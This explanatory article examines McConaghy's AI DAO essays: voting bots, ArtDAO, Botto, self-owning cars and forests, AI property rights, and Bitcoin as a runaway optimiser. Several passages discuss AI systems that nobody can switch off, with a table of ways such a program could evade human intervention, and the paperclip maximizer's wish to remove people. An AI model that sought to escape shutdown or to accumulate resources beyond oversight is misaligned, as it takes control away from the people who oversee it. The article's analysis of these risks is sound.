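# Trent McConaghy's essays on AI DAOs: AI systems that own themselves on blockchains

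## What an AI DAO is, and the first example: bots that vote in an investment fund

An AI DAO is a program or organization that holds money on a blockchain and uses artificial intelligence to make its decisions. The term comes from Trent McConaghy, a Canadian AI researcher and blockchain entrepreneur. In essays published between 2016 and 2018, he argued that such programs could earn, spend and save without a human owner, and that people might be unable to stop them. His first worked example was a set of simple programs that cast votes in an investment fund.

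McConaghy came to the subject from chip design. Rise of AI's *Trent McConaghy*, a conference biography, traces his career from AI research at Canada's defence department to Analog Design Automation, a "machine creativity" company whose software designed circuits. Synopsys bought it in 2004. His next company, Solido, used AI to help chipmakers cope with variation in manufacturing, and Siemens bought it in 2017. He also earned a doctorate at KU Leuven in Belgium and, according to Dataconomy's *Trent McConaghy*, 20 patents. He then turned to blockchains. Ascribe (2013) registered and sold digital art, BigchainDB (2015) was a database with blockchain features, and Ocean Protocol (2017) is a project for trading data.

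The writings that matter here are these:

- *AI DAOs*, Parts I and II (2016), which define the term and introduce both the voting bots and ArtDAO, a program that sells its own art.
- *Blockchains for Artificial Intelligence*, a talk in November 2016 and an article that December, which places self-owning AI beside more ordinary uses such as sharing training data.
- *Can Blockchains Go Rogue?* (2018), which treats Bitcoin as an optimiser out of control.
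- *Nature 2.0* (2018), which describes a hopeful future of self-owning machines and ecosystems.

### Blockchains, DAOs and The DAO

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep and no single party can alter. Bitcoin uses one to track payments. Ethereum, a later blockchain, also stores smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move funds by their own rules. In an interview from about 2019, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 13*, McConaghy compared smart contracts with Amazon's website. Amazon can shut down its site because the code runs on the company's own servers, while a smart contract has no single host. A token is a unit of value issued on a blockchain, and it may carry voting rights. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, combines these elements into an organization in which smart contracts control the rules and funds.

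People disagree about how autonomous a DAO must be. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, a glossary entry in the journal Internet Policy Review, lists several definitions in use. In *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2014) sorted organizations by whether people or machines direct them, at the center, and do the work, at the edges. McConaghy's essays use the same vocabulary. An ordinary company has people in both positions. A DAO has "automation at the center, humans at the edges", which means a program sets the terms and pays people for tasks it cannot do itself. A full AI needs people in neither position. Buterin added that a DAO must own something valuable that it can use to reward people.

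He also separated DAOs from plain decentralized organizations, in which the members make the decisions and the blockchain enforces them. He admitted that the line is hard to draw, and proposed testing whether it counts as a fault when a majority of members band together to steer the organization. It does in a DAO, but in a decentralized organization that is how things should work, as in any democracy.

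By that test, The DAO, the most famous DAO, barely qualified. It launched on Ethereum in the spring of 2016 as an investment fund without managers. Investors bought tokens with ether, Ethereum's currency, and the fund grew to roughly $150 million. Anyone could propose a project, the token holders voted, and the contract paid the winners. A proposal needed a majority and a quorum, which was a minimum share of all tokens taking part in the vote. A holder who disliked the fund's direction could "split", taking a share of the ether into a new fund of the same kind. Curators, a few people from the Ethereum community, had to approve the addresses that received payments.

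In June 2016 an attacker used the split function to take about a third of the fund's ether. The contract sent out ether before it reduced the recipient's balance, so the attacker's program could withdraw the same money repeatedly before the balance changed.

In *AI DAOs*, McConaghy writes of The DAO in the present tense and advises its token holders on how to vote. That fits a text drafted before the theft, though he could also have written it in the days just after. *Blockchains for Artificial Intelligence* came about five months later. By then, McConaghy was describing unstoppable programs to readers who had seen a thief use a bug to take much of the money in the best-known one.

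### Two definitions and a missing link

McConaghy gave two definitions of an AI DAO together: "a DAO that uses AI technology", or AI technology that runs on a decentralized network of computers. The first is broad enough to include mundane cases, such as a DAO whose members ask a chatbot to summarise proposals. His December 2016 article defined an AI DAO more strictly, as an AI that owns itself and that nobody can turn off. Such a system repeatedly takes in information, updates its internal state and acts, and it has the resources to keep going. His boldest prediction, that "the first AI billionaire is coming", requires an AI DAO in something like this stricter sense.

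The argument for combining AI and DAOs is that each supplies what the other lacks. AI programs lack resources. In McConaghy's example, an agent in the video game Minecraft could pile up goods in the game and still have no effect outside it. DAOs have money but can't make decisions on their own. The DAO, for example, had $150 million and a set of rules, but relied on people to vote. *Autonomous Building Cyber-Physical Systems Using Decentralized Autonomous Organizations, Digital Twins* (2024), a paper on self-managing buildings, credits McConaghy with proposing the combination.

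Trading programs already moved large sums in 2016, but through accounts that belonged to a bank or a fund. A smart contract adds an account that needs no legal owner. McConaghy called the potential impact of joining AI and DAOs "multiplicative", but that impact would be small if either part contributed little, and the decision-makers he proposed for The DAO used very limited AI.

### Edges, center and swarm

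McConaghy named three places where the AI could sit. The blockchain software company Aragon later explained them in *The Future of DAOs is Powered by AI*, a post from around early 2023, judging by its place in Aragon's list of articles.

AI programs replace the human participants at the edges of the DAO. The core contract doesn't need to change, because it counts valid votes and a bot's vote is as valid as a person's. Under his scheme, Buterin would have classed a DAO with automation at both the center and the edges as an AI, because it has no people left in it.

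When the AI is at the center, it works directly with the contract that controls the treasury. Aragon gives the example of a program that trades the DAO's assets without waiting for a vote on each trade. *QOC DAO* (2025) describes a design that automates the vote. Software identifies the groups that a proposal affects and creates an AI agent to represent each one. The agents then score the proposal against a set of criteria. In the last of three stages of development, the DAO adopts the combined score as its decision, with no human check. Applicants receive a report of the scores, so those who are rejected can see why.

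A swarm is a group of many simple agents, like ants, whose combined behaviour is cleverer than that of any one of them. Aragon imagines separate agents that check prices, make trades, draft proposals and look for good returns. Together they would act as an asset manager. This is the vaguest of the three ideas. Somebody would have to design the division of labour in Aragon's example, whereas McConaghy hoped that intelligence would emerge from the agents' interaction.

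### From "always yes" to a neural network

The voting bots belong at the edges, and McConaghy called them the simplest way to begin. A holder of The DAO's tokens would hand control of them to another smart contract, which would decide in the holder's place whether to count towards the quorum, whether to vote yes or no, and whether to split. *AI DAOs* describes a series of such bots, each more complex than the one before.

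The simplest bot votes yes on every proposal. It was a baseline to get the system running, and McConaghy did not claim it was AI. It also leaves the fund open to theft, because once such bots hold most of the votes, a proposal to pay the entire treasury to its author will pass.

The next option is for the bots to vote at random, based on the hashes of earlier blocks. A hash is a random-looking number computed from a block's contents, so a bot might vote yes if the number is even and no if it is odd. This is hardly safer, because if all the bots read the same hash in the same way, they vote alike, and a bad proposal passes half the time. Someone who submits it five times, with a new hash for each vote, has a 31 in 32 chance of getting it passed at least once.

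The linear classifier is the first bot that looks at the proposal. It turns the proposal into numbers, multiplies each by a weight that reflects its importance, adds up the results and votes yes if the total passes a threshold. In symbols, with inputs *x* and weights *w*, the vote is yes when

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ > threshold.

McConaghy gave no numbers. Those in the table are invented, purely as an illustration, and the threshold is 1.0.

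| Input | Value | Weight | Value × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit of the project's code (1 = yes, 0 = no) | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Earlier projects the applicant has finished | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Share of the treasury requested, in percent | 4 | −0.6 | −2.4 |
| Total | | | 1.1 |

The total of 1.1 is above the threshold, so the bot votes yes. If the applicant had asked for 5 percent of the treasury, the last line would have been −3.0, the total 0.5 and the vote no. But anyone can read code on a public blockchain, so an applicant could check the weights and ask for 2.5 percent twice. Each request would score 2.0 and pass easily, giving the applicant the 5 percent that the bot would have refused in a single request.

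The inputs are also a problem. A smart contract cannot verify on its own whether an audit took place, so somebody has to supply that information. Buterin noted in 2014 that there is little difference between making a decision and controlling all the information behind it.

McConaghy's most advanced bot is a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. Each new proposal changes the state, and the vote depends on both the state and the proposal. Such a bot could in principle remember last week's request for 2.5 percent and turn down this week's. It would have to learn this from examples, though, and a fund a few weeks old had no record of good and bad investments to learn from. Its owner would also find it much harder to check than a table of three weights. That difficulty casts some doubt on the hope, still expressed in *DAO-enabled decentralized physical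 AI* (2026), that AI can vote as a delegate while preserving what token holders want.

McConaghy mainly expected the bots to increase turnout. In a passage that Aragon quotes, he wrote that token holders are busy and that with bots voting for them "we'd always get quorum!" He was right that bots would reach the required number, but a quorum is meant to show that enough holders cared about a proposal to take part. A bot that votes on everything doesn't show that anyone has read the proposal.

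### Turning the bots off

McConaghy then imagined every token holder in The DAO doing this. The result, he wrote, would be "$150M under management by AI, that you can't turn off".

That follows only if the holder cannot take back control. A holder who merely authorises a bot to vote, and can cancel the authorisation, can still switch the bot off. The holder loses that power by sending the tokens to a contract with no function for returning them. McConaghy's wording allows either arrangement, but investors are less likely to accept the second, because they could never sell their tokens. The option to split would not help them, because McConaghy gives the bot that decision too.

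Even the cancellable kind could be hard to stop in practice, because each holder can switch off only their own bot. If bots vote with all the tokens, the holders of more than half the tokens must switch off their bots and vote themselves to be sure of outvoting the remaining bots. But these holders delegated because they were too busy to vote. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) warns that people keep little real control as AI agents replace human activity in DAOs. It also warns of a return to centralization, and that could happen if most holders chose the same bot.

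However, despite the phrase "can't turn off", people had ways to stop The DAO's bots or override their votes. The curators could refuse to approve a payment address, whatever the bots had voted. The more sophisticated bots would also have needed somewhere to run. In the interview on The Jim Rutt Show, McConaghy conceded that running a neural network of any real size directly on a blockchain is not very feasible. If the network runs on a rented server, the hosting company can stop it, leaving the tokens in place but unmanaged. The people who ran Ethereum's computers also had power over the whole fund, as they showed that July when they reversed the theft.

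Aragon's later design assumes the opposite, that a DAO will want to dismiss its AI. The AI is a plugin, an add-on to which the DAO grants specific permissions. It may trade with the treasury up to a set value, and a larger trade triggers a vote. If the DAO prefers another strategy, it revokes the plugin's permission and grants permission to a replacement.

The weak point is that bots may control the vote to revoke an AI's permissions. According to Aragon's documentation, the power to change permissions typically belongs to the DAO's own contract, which acts on instructions from a governance contract, such as a majority vote or a group of keyholders who must sign together. Under majority voting, dismissing the AI therefore usually takes a proposal and a vote. That works well against a trading program at the center as long as people cast the votes. If the holders have passed their votes to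 bots at the edges, the bots decide whether the trading program stays. A DAO can avoid this with a newer Aragon tool that restricts each governance process to chosen functions. The bots could then approve routine payments while a group of human keyholders kept the power to remove an AI.

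## Businesses that own themselves: the art seller and the self-driving car

The voting bots could only spend money that investors had already put into The DAO. McConaghy's next example was a program that would earn its own. ArtDAO makes pictures, sells them and keeps the money, and *AI DAOs* gives the procedure as a recipe:

1. An AI art engine generates an image. McConaghy suggested neural networks or genetic programming, a method that improves small programs by mutating and recombining the best of them.
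2. ArtDAO claims the image as its work through ascribe, McConaghy's own company, which records the claim and the time on a blockchain.
3. It issues several editions through ascribe, much as a printmaker issues several prints of one etching.
4. It offers the editions on a marketplace. This could be an ordinary company such as Getty or Shopify, or OpenBazaar, a network where buyers and sellers dealt with each other directly.
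5. A buyer pays in ether, which goes to ArtDAO, and ascribe passes the buyer the rights to resell the work and display it in public.
6. ArtDAO makes another image and starts again, a little richer.

Running an art engine on Ethereum could be expensive, so McConaghy proposed renting computers from Amazon or through Golem, a network of people who rent out their machines. The images could be stored with Amazon or on decentralized services such as Storj and Filecoin. The smart contract would do little more than hold the ether and pay the bills. Amazon and Shopify open accounts for people and companies, so somebody would have to sign up on ArtDAO's behalf. The decentralized services avoided that problem, but some barely existed in 2016, and Filecoin didn't open until 2020. Mafrur (2025) reviewed the leading projects that sell AI services for tokens and found that many still do much of their computing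 off the blockchain.

### Choosing the artist by betting

McConaghy's second recipe is closer to The DAO. ArtDAO first sells tokens to the public in a crowdsale and holds the proceeds. It has no art engine yet. Anyone can propose one, and ArtDAO chooses by futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's scheme for making decisions through prediction markets.

Each proposal gets its own market, where traders bet on how much ArtDAO would earn in two months with that engine. Suppose the markets forecast 30 ether for one engine, 45 for another and 20 for a third. ArtDAO adopts the second and closes the other two markets. The remaining market continues as an ordinary bet on how much the art will sell for.

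ArtDAO is also the market maker, which means it is always ready to take the other side of a bet. It will tend to lose money to traders who know more than it does, and in effect this is how it pays for their information. Traders can also cheat by buying pictures themselves. Someone who would win 10 ether if sales are high could spend 5 on the pictures and still make a profit.

Outside contractors then run the chosen engine through TrueBit, a system for buying computation and checking the result. A contractor posts an answer along with a deposit, and anyone who thinks the answer is wrong can challenge it. The two sides narrow their dispute to a single step of the calculation, which the blockchain runs to see who is right. This can show that the contractor ran the engine correctly, but not that the picture is any good.

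### When the program dies

In the second recipe ArtDAO "dies" when its ether runs out, unless someone revives it. An invented budget shows how close that point might be. The treasury starts with 9 ether and pays 1.8 ether a month for computing and storage. Each edition sells for 0.25 ether, of which the marketplace keeps a tenth, leaving 0.225. The monthly change in the treasury is

0.225 × editions sold − 1.8.

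| Editions sold per month | Income (ether) | Change in treasury (ether) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.7 | +0.9 | 19.8 ether after a year |
| 8 | 1.8 | 0 | Stays at 9 ether |
| 4 | 0.9 | −0.9 | Dies after ten months |

Exchange rates can also bankrupt the art seller. If suppliers charge in dollars and ether loses half its value, the monthly bill doubles to 3.6 ether. Twelve sales at the old price in ether still bring in 2.7 ether, so the treasury shrinks by 0.9 ether a month instead of growing by that amount.

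In his last step, McConaghy has ArtDAO repeat the cycle and get wealthier, which assumes that people will keep buying its art. But an art engine can produce any number of images, and anyone could copy ArtDAO's public code and start a competing business.

### Botto

In 2021 the German artist Mario Klingemann launched Botto, an AI artist that follows much of the recipe. He described it in nearly the same terms in Fortune's *An ‘inverse cyborg’ named Botto is using AI and blockchain technology* (2025), saying that Botto produces images and that by selling them "it makes money that keeps it alive". By March 2026 its works had sold for more than $6 million, according to Chung and Holland's *This artist has made millions of dollars. And it’s not even human* (2026).

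Simon Hudson, who leads the DAO that manages Botto, explained the weekly routine in an interview with Meier (2026), *Inside the BottoDAO*. The software generates about 70,000 images, and a "taste model" picks a few hundred for the DAO's members to vote on. The winner goes to auction, and the votes influence what the software makes next.

| ArtDAO | Botto |
|---|---|
| An AI generates the image | Software writes the prompts and runs image models such as Stable Diffusion |
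| The program registers it and issues several editions | The week's winning image becomes a single token |
| The program sells the editions for ether | SuperRare, an online marketplace, auctions the token for ether |
| The program keeps the proceeds | People share the proceeds with a treasury, and people hold its keys |
| Repeat | Weekly since 2021 |

Botto departs from the recipe in the fourth row. Under the rules in *Treasury*, a page of Botto's documentation, the project receives 85 percent of the auction price and splits it equally between voters and the treasury. A sale at 10 ether brings each 4.25 ether. Team members hold all six keys to the treasury, and spending from it requires three. Later votes diverted part of the revenue to a reserve that supports trading in Botto's token.

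Botto's accounts show how much the sharing costs. A Botto budget from 2023 put average revenue at $100,500 a month. Half of that, $50,250, went to the treasury, which would lose about $21,000 a month once it took over the salaries and its costs reached $71,412. If it had kept all the revenue, as ArtDAO would, it would have gained about $29,000 a month. But revenue might have been lower without the voters, who select and discuss the art, and some of whom presumably attract buyers. In 2025 a Botto treasury proposal listed about $2.8 million in ether against yearly spending of about $1 million, most of it in ordinary money. It proposed keeping at least three months' spending in a token pegged to the dollar, to guard against a fall in ether's price like the one that ruined the hypothetical ArtDAO.

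In April 2025, *BIP-78* (Manny, 2025) proposed giving the software its own money by putting 5 percent of revenue into an "autonomy wallet". According to the full text on Botto's forum, people would hold the keys until the AI could manage the funds itself. The DAO rejected the proposal, with 73.8 percent voting against. A month later, *BIP-78 v2* (Manny, 2025) left out the wallet and passed with 98.1 percent in favor. The second version also changed the amount going to the trading reserve, so the wallet may not have been the only objection.

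Members have been more willing to let the software make decisions about taste. In May 2026 they unanimously approved a trial that Manny set out in *BIP-96*. Each week, the software publishes its own choice from the 20 leading images. The image with the most votes is still the one put up for sale.

Botto shows that collectors will pay for a machine's art for years. It is weaker evidence that a program could find those collectors on its own. Hudson told Meier that Klingemann's reputation helped Botto's reception, and told Chung and Holland that he didn't know how repeatable its success was. Weiss (2026), in *Crypto’s most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*, reported that investors and founders had lost enthusiasm for DAOs in general, but that Botto was among the DAOs that had survived.

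### From online services to cars

The first ArtDAO recipe starts with an AI and gives it a treasury. McConaghy discussed other routes in the second part of *AI DAOs*, which the blog post *AI robot and AI assistant* dates to 18 June 2016, the day after the theft from The DAO. One route is to start with a DAO and add AI, as with the voting bots. Another is to start with an online service, such as a website that designs logos, and automate it until it needs no staff or owner. By October 2018 there was a fourth route, which starts with a physical service such as Uber. It appears in *Web3 notes* (Fairhead, 2018), a listener's record of a conference session on Nature 2.0.

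How a business becomes an AI DAO doesn't determine where it uses AI. A taxi service could have AI at the center to set the fares, at the edges to drive the cars, or in a swarm of cars that coordinate among themselves.

McConaghy's main example in *Nature 2.0*, published in June 2018, was a self-driving taxi that would also own itself. It would carry passengers, pay for its fuel and repairs from the fares, and send the profit to a blockchain that distributes a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Anyone with some proof of being human would receive an equal share. In the excerpts in P2P Foundation's *Nature 2.0*, McConaghy credits the idea to JP Doomernik and extends it to trucks, roads and power grids. The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN) reported on the plan.

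The idea of self-owning machines was already several years old. *terra0* (Seidler, Kolling and Hampshire, 2016) traces it to a Bitcoin forum in 2011, where a user called julz imagined a program with its own wallet that buys hosting and sells services. Gregory Maxwell replied with StorJ, a file-storage program that would pay for its own servers. It would be too simple to improve itself, so people would propose changes, and each would have to pay for a trial copy. Mike Hearn, a Bitcoin developer and former Google employee, later suggested self-owning taxis. A passenger would announce a destination on an open market called Tradenet, nearby cars would bid for the ride, and the passenger's phone could choose by price, track record and comfort. Hearn wanted such a car to earn only "a little bit of profit" as a reserve.

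### Could the cars pay for a basic income?

McConaghy expected the self-driving car to make a healthy profit because it "doesn’t have any human mouths to feed directly". He counted only fuel and maintenance as costs, which leaves out insurance and the price of the next car.

Suppose a car drives 40,000 paid miles a year at a fare of $1 a mile, and all its costs, including savings for a replacement, come to 75 cents a mile. These figures are invented but fairly generous, and they give a profit of $10,000 a year. A basic income of $1,000 a month costs $12,000 a year, so each recipient needs the profits of 1.2 full-time taxis. A million such cars would make a yearly profit of $10 billion, or about $37 for each of roughly 270 million American adults.

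The fare is unlikely to stay at $1 a mile. If one car can make a profit of 25 cents a mile, others will offer the ride for less, and Hearn's bidding system would make them very easy for passengers to find. In the simplest version of this objection, fares fall to 75 cents a mile, which leaves no profit to distribute.

That goes slightly too far, because most rival cars would belong to investors. Investors who expect an 8 percent return on a $40,000 car need $3,200 a year, or 8 cents a mile, and will not run cars for long at less than 83 cents a mile. A self-owning car has no investors to pay, so it could charge the same 83 cents and give the 8 cents away.

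| Fare per mile | Yearly profit per car | Cars needed per recipient |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $10,000 | 1.2 |
| $0.83 | $3,200 | 3.75 |
| $0.75 | $0 | No number is enough |

But a car has investors unless somebody donated it or it has paid them off. The basic income in the middle row is the return on a gift of $40,000 per car, and a charity could earn the same return by buying shares. Passengers would gain from the cheaper fares, though people who rarely take taxis would gain little.

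Roads and power grids are more promising, since their users often have no alternative and prices need not fall to cost. But the money for the basic income would then come from tolls and electricity bills, paid largely by the people who receive that income, so the system would work much like a tax collected by a machine.

### Forests with wallets

McConaghy wanted to extend self-ownership to nature. Courts and legislatures had begun to give legal rights to rivers and other ecosystems, and he proposed adding AI to make their decisions and blockchain wallets to hold their money. Over time, this might end the ecosystems' dependence on human stewards. The legal precedents give them less independence. New Zealand's Whanganui River is a legal person, but two people act in its name. McConaghy also cited a bill of rights for Lake Erie in Ohio, which a federal judge struck down in 2020.

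The terra0 paper, written by three artists in Berlin in May 2016, contains a fuller plan. The founders buy a forest and sign it over to a smart contract in exchange for tokens, which represent the forest's debt to them. Every six months, a program analyses satellite pictures, estimates the number and age of the trees, and calculates how much wood the forest can lose without shrinking. The contract sells licences to cut that amount and uses the income to buy back the founders' tokens. Once it has them all, the forest owns itself.

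The forest project addresses the question of who initially pays for the machine, which McConaghy's car example leaves open. It also shows how little AI a self-owning business might need. In the simplest version, the contract follows fixed rules, and the founders still adjust the program by hand when the forest buys more land. But signing land over to a smart contract has no legal effect unless a land registry accepts the contract as an owner. Seidler and colleagues placed the project in a "legal grey area".

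McConaghy called *Nature 2.0* the positive framing of AI DAOs. He acknowledged a darker one, in which people "inadvertently give all our control to the bots", and referred readers to another article and a talk about it. This outcome could follow from his own premises, because if machines own the cars, roads and grids, people may own nothing and rent everything from AI DAOs. The hopeful version differs only in its rule that the machines give their profits away. That rule would put them at a disadvantage, because cars that spend their profits on more cars will soon outnumber cars that donate them. The terra0 forest, which expands by buying land, is closer to the cars that reinvest. Self-owning machines might also compete with each other, and Fairhead noted one of the session's open questions: "what happens when the roads want to eat the forests?"

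### Could an AI buy a house?

McConaghy took these ideas to Consensus 2017, a large blockchain conference in New York. In the abstract of a talk that year, *Blockchains for Artificial Intelligence* (listed on PyVideo), he predicted "the first AI millionaires". This was a little more cautious than *AI DAOs*, in which he had promised a billionaire.

One listener later wrote a post for the blog of DataRobot, an AI software company, asking whether a program like ArtDAO could save enough bitcoin to buy the writer's house. For that to happen, the writer said, cryptocurrency would have to rival ordinary money as a store of value, and a critical mass of transactions, such as house sales, would have to move from central registries to blockchains. The writer thought both were possible but did not expect an AI to buy the house anytime soon.

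The first condition matters less than it seems, because a seller who wants dollars can exchange the bitcoin. The second is not enough on its own. If the previous owner refuses to leave, the buyer needs a court to evict them, and the court has to recognise the buyer as able to own a house.

McConaghy saw that the law would be a problem for ArtDAO too. A program could not hold the copyright in its images because it was not human. It would owe sales tax and income tax, but if it kept all its earnings, the government would have no person to bill. He thought this might push governments to recognise AIs as persons who can hold copyrights and pay taxes. He pointed to a proposal in the European Parliament to treat robots as "electronic persons", a status the EU never created.

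American copyright law has since moved further from what he hoped for. The US Copyright Office's 2023 test, as the Center for Art Law describes it, is whether the AI's contribution was "mechanical reproduction" or expressed the author's "own mental conception". ArtDAO has no human author, and in 2025 a federal appeals court confirmed that copyright requires one. Anyone could therefore copy ArtDAO's pictures, and the display right it sells in step 5 would be worthless because everyone would already have it. The business could still work, since collectors who buy from Botto are mainly buying a token that identifies the original.

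Forming a company offers a way around the tax and ownership problems. In 2021 Wyoming gave DAOs the legal powers of limited liability companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2021). Such a company can own a car and be taxed without anyone having to decide that an AI is a person. Builders of wallets for AI agents also tend to assume that somebody owns the money. *ERC-8196* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026), an Ethereum standard, lets an agent's wallet pay only with cryptographic proof that the payment complies with a policy set by "the asset owner".

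### Property rights as a safety measure

McConaghy expected governments to grant AIs rights in order to tax them. Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI labs, wants to grant AIs property rights to protect people. In a February 2026 interview with Filan, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he argued that AIs that own property would depend on the security of property in general, and would be reluctant to endanger it by robbing or killing humans. If AIs could also demand wages and refuse tasks, he said, companies would have a commercial reason to build AIs that want to do the work.

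Assadi would extend these rights only to AIs whose goals stay consistent across situations, not to current AIs. He imagines that people might eventually do no work and live on income from their land and shares, which would make humans the landlords instead of the tenants they are in the rental nightmare.

His main analogy is that the other 49 states could change the constitution and divide up Alaska's property, worth about a trillion dollars, but each would then have to fear being next. He also cites Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all land and factories and industrial output fell by 80 percent. Russia was also in a civil war, so the confiscations can't account for the whole drop.

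Filan objected that property rights are useful because they let productive people coordinate and invest. If humans no longer produce anything, AIs could exclude them and keep the system for everyone who still does. Assadi replied that each generation of AIs will expect a better one to replace it, so an AI that will still own its savings once it is obsolete has reason to oppose taking property from those who no longer produce anything. Filan noted that this assumes continuing progress. Assadi then suggested that AIs might avoid obsolescence through upgrades, and asked why humans could not be upgraded too. Filan answered that an AI's workings are much easier to inspect and alter than a brain.

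Assadi's argument also depends on AIs holding their wealth within the same legal system as people, and McConaghy's design makes AIs less reliant on that system. Cryptographic keys secure ArtDAO's ether, and would still do so if courts stopped protecting human property. A self-owning car would still need courts to stop people from stealing it, but an AI with most of its wealth in cryptocurrency would have much less to lose if legal protection ended.

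## Whether anyone could switch it off: the example of Bitcoin

The art seller and the taxi were hypothetical. In 2018 McConaghy argued that one runaway program already existed and was using as much electricity as a country. He made the case in *Can Blockchains Go Rogue?*, which the technology conference Infoshare reposted. The program was Bitcoin, and his argument has four premises:

1. Objectives are hard to specify. An optimiser pursues the goal its designer wrote down, which may not be the goal the designer had in mind.
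2. An optimiser with a bad objective needs resources to do harm, but it doesn't need to be intelligent.
3. People can unplug an AI that runs in one place. They cannot unplug one that runs on a decentralized network.
4. Bitcoin is a decentralized optimiser with vast resources. It pays block rewards, which are new coins for the people who maintain its records, and they compete for the coins by using electricity.

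He concluded that Bitcoin is "a life form that we basically can't stop".

The first premise came from his work on software that designed amplifiers from scratch. One run left wires dangling, so he added a rule that every node must have more than one connection. The next design sent a current 100 times too large through one wire. He added a rule against that too, and after a dozen or so rules he looked for another method.

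He then turned to the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In it, an AI's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It realises that people might switch it off, and that their bodies contain atoms it could turn into paperclips, so it prefers a world without people. McConaghy thought an AI too stupid to work this out could be just as dangerous, because a program that nobody can switch off doesn't need to outwit anyone. His argument therefore depends mainly on the third premise.

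In *How Blockchains Increase Artificial Responsibility* (2018), the law professor Adam Kolber defended something close to the second premise. He wrote that people fear machines having control, which is different from intelligence. He called a machine's power over important matters "artificial responsibility" when people have little chance to veto its decisions or take the power back. A superintelligence without such power is fairly harmless unless it can talk people into doing what it wants. Bitcoin has almost no intelligence but a good deal of artificial responsibility, since it moves billions of dollars with no person, bank or government in charge.

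But Bitcoin controls only its own records and coins. It doesn't control power stations, and can only offer people a reward that makes buying electricity worthwhile. This difference explains much of what went wrong with McConaghy's forecast.

### The forecast for July 2019

About every ten minutes, Bitcoin's network pays a reward (12.5 bitcoins at the time) to the first "miner" to solve a puzzle by guessing. The more guesses a miner's machines make, the better its chance of winning. The hash rate is the number of guesses that all miners make each second. A high hash rate protects the network because an attacker would have to match everyone else's computing power. McConaghy therefore described Bitcoin's objective function as maximizing security by maximizing the hash rate, which it does by maximizing electricity use.

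He wrote that Bitcoin was on track to use more electricity than the United States by July 2019. Eric Holthaus had given the same date in a December 2017 article for the environmental magazine Grist, republished by Naked Capitalism (2017). Holthaus expected Bitcoin to use as much electricity as the whole world by February 2020.

Both dates assume compound growth. The World Economic Forum (2017) reported that Bitcoin was using 33 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity a year, and that its use was growing by 25 percent a month. At that rate it would pass American consumption after 21 months, in September 2019. FinanceFeeds' *Bitcoin will kill us* put recent growth at just under 30 percent. If that is a monthly rate, Bitcoin would pass American consumption after about 19 months, in July 2019.

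The actual figures were far lower. Bitcoin used about 29 TWh in the first half of 2019, according to the International Energy Agency's 2019 commentary *Bitcoin energy use*. American customers bought 3,811 TWh of electricity over the full year, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Electric Power Monthly* (2026). The later estimates in the table are from Neumueller (2023), *Bitcoin electricity consumption*.

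| | Electricity (TWh) |
|---|---|
| Bitcoin, 2018 | 45 |
| Bitcoin, January to June 2019 | 29 |
| Bitcoin, 2021 | 89.0 |
| Bitcoin, 2022 | 95.5 |
| United States, 2019 | 3,811 |

At its pace in early 2019, Bitcoin would have used 58 TWh in a year, or 1.5 percent of US electricity use. In July 2019, *Bitcoin uses more energy than the whole of Switzerland* (Cuthbertson, 2019) compared Bitcoin with a much smaller country than the United States. McConaghy also wrote of "energy", although the forecast covered only electricity.

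### Why the growth stopped

The forecast took a growth rate from a few exceptional months and assumed it would last. *Talking Sense About Bitcoin Electricity Use* (Koomey, 2018) compared two estimates whose totals differed by more than half, but both showed consumption growing about fourfold between February 2017 and January 2018. At that rate, roughly 14 percent a month, the crossing would not have come until the end of 2020. Koomey, who has studied computers' electricity use for decades, recalled a similar mistake from the 1990s. Internet traffic briefly doubled every 100 days, and investors who expected that to continue wasted billions of dollars on unneeded cables.

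Even a better growth rate would have missed the limit built into Bitcoin. When more machines join, the network makes the puzzle harder, so that rewards still arrive about every ten minutes. In 2019 all the miners together were competing for some 657,000 new bitcoins a year, plus transaction fees, and they could not go on spending more on electricity than those coins were worth. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a common assumption in these estimates, America's electricity would have cost them about $190 billion. Leaving out the fees, the price of one bitcoin would have had to be at least

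$190 billion ÷ 657,000 ≈ $290,000.

HITB's *The Hard Math Behind Bitcoin's Global Warming Problem* noted that a bitcoin cost more than $16,000 in December 2017. At that price, miners could have bought only about 210 TWh of electricity with all their rewards. The price fell by 80 percent over the next year. The reward halves about every four years, so the price must double that often to keep miners' income level.

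The last step in McConaghy's argument, that a higher hash rate means more electricity use, is weak too. Miners want profit, so they look for machines that make more guesses with less power. Cambridge Judge Business School's *A deep dive into Bitcoin's environmental impact* reported that the hash rate rose by 75.8 percent between January 2021 and September 2022, while estimated electricity use fell by 1.1 percent. This may not continue, since Neumueller found that hardware has been improving more slowly since 2020. Bitcoin's consumption in 2022 was still about twice the 2018 figure, at 0.38 percent of the world's electricity. That is a lot for a payment network, but unlike a paperclip maximizer, Bitcoin mining slows down when the price of what it produces falls.

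### What an AI DAO depends on

The third premise could still be true even though the forecast was wrong. McConaghy quoted the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, who wrote that Bitcoin lives "because it can pay people to keep it alive". These payments protect Bitcoin as long as people accept them. An AI DAO would depend on people in more ways than Bitcoin, because it would also have to run an AI model and buy things.

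| What it needs | Who can intervene | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Computers to run the AI | The owner of the computers | The program may have copies elsewhere |
| Computers to run the blockchain | Governments, by banning them | Computers in other countries keep running |
| Keys to its money | Anyone else who holds them, such as a wallet company | The program may hold the only set |
| Funds | Customers, by not buying | Savings may last for years |
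| Exchanges that convert its tokens into ordinary money | The exchanges and their regulators | Some exchanges check their customers poorly |
| The blockchain's rules | The people who run and use the blockchain | Most of them have to agree |

China tested the second of these controls when it banned Bitcoin mining in 2021. In 2019, the IEA had estimated that 60 to 70 percent of mining took place there. After the ban, so many miners needed space abroad that some put new machines into storage. But China could not switch Bitcoin off by acting alone. The network kept running, and by Neumueller's estimate it used more electricity in 2022 than in 2021.

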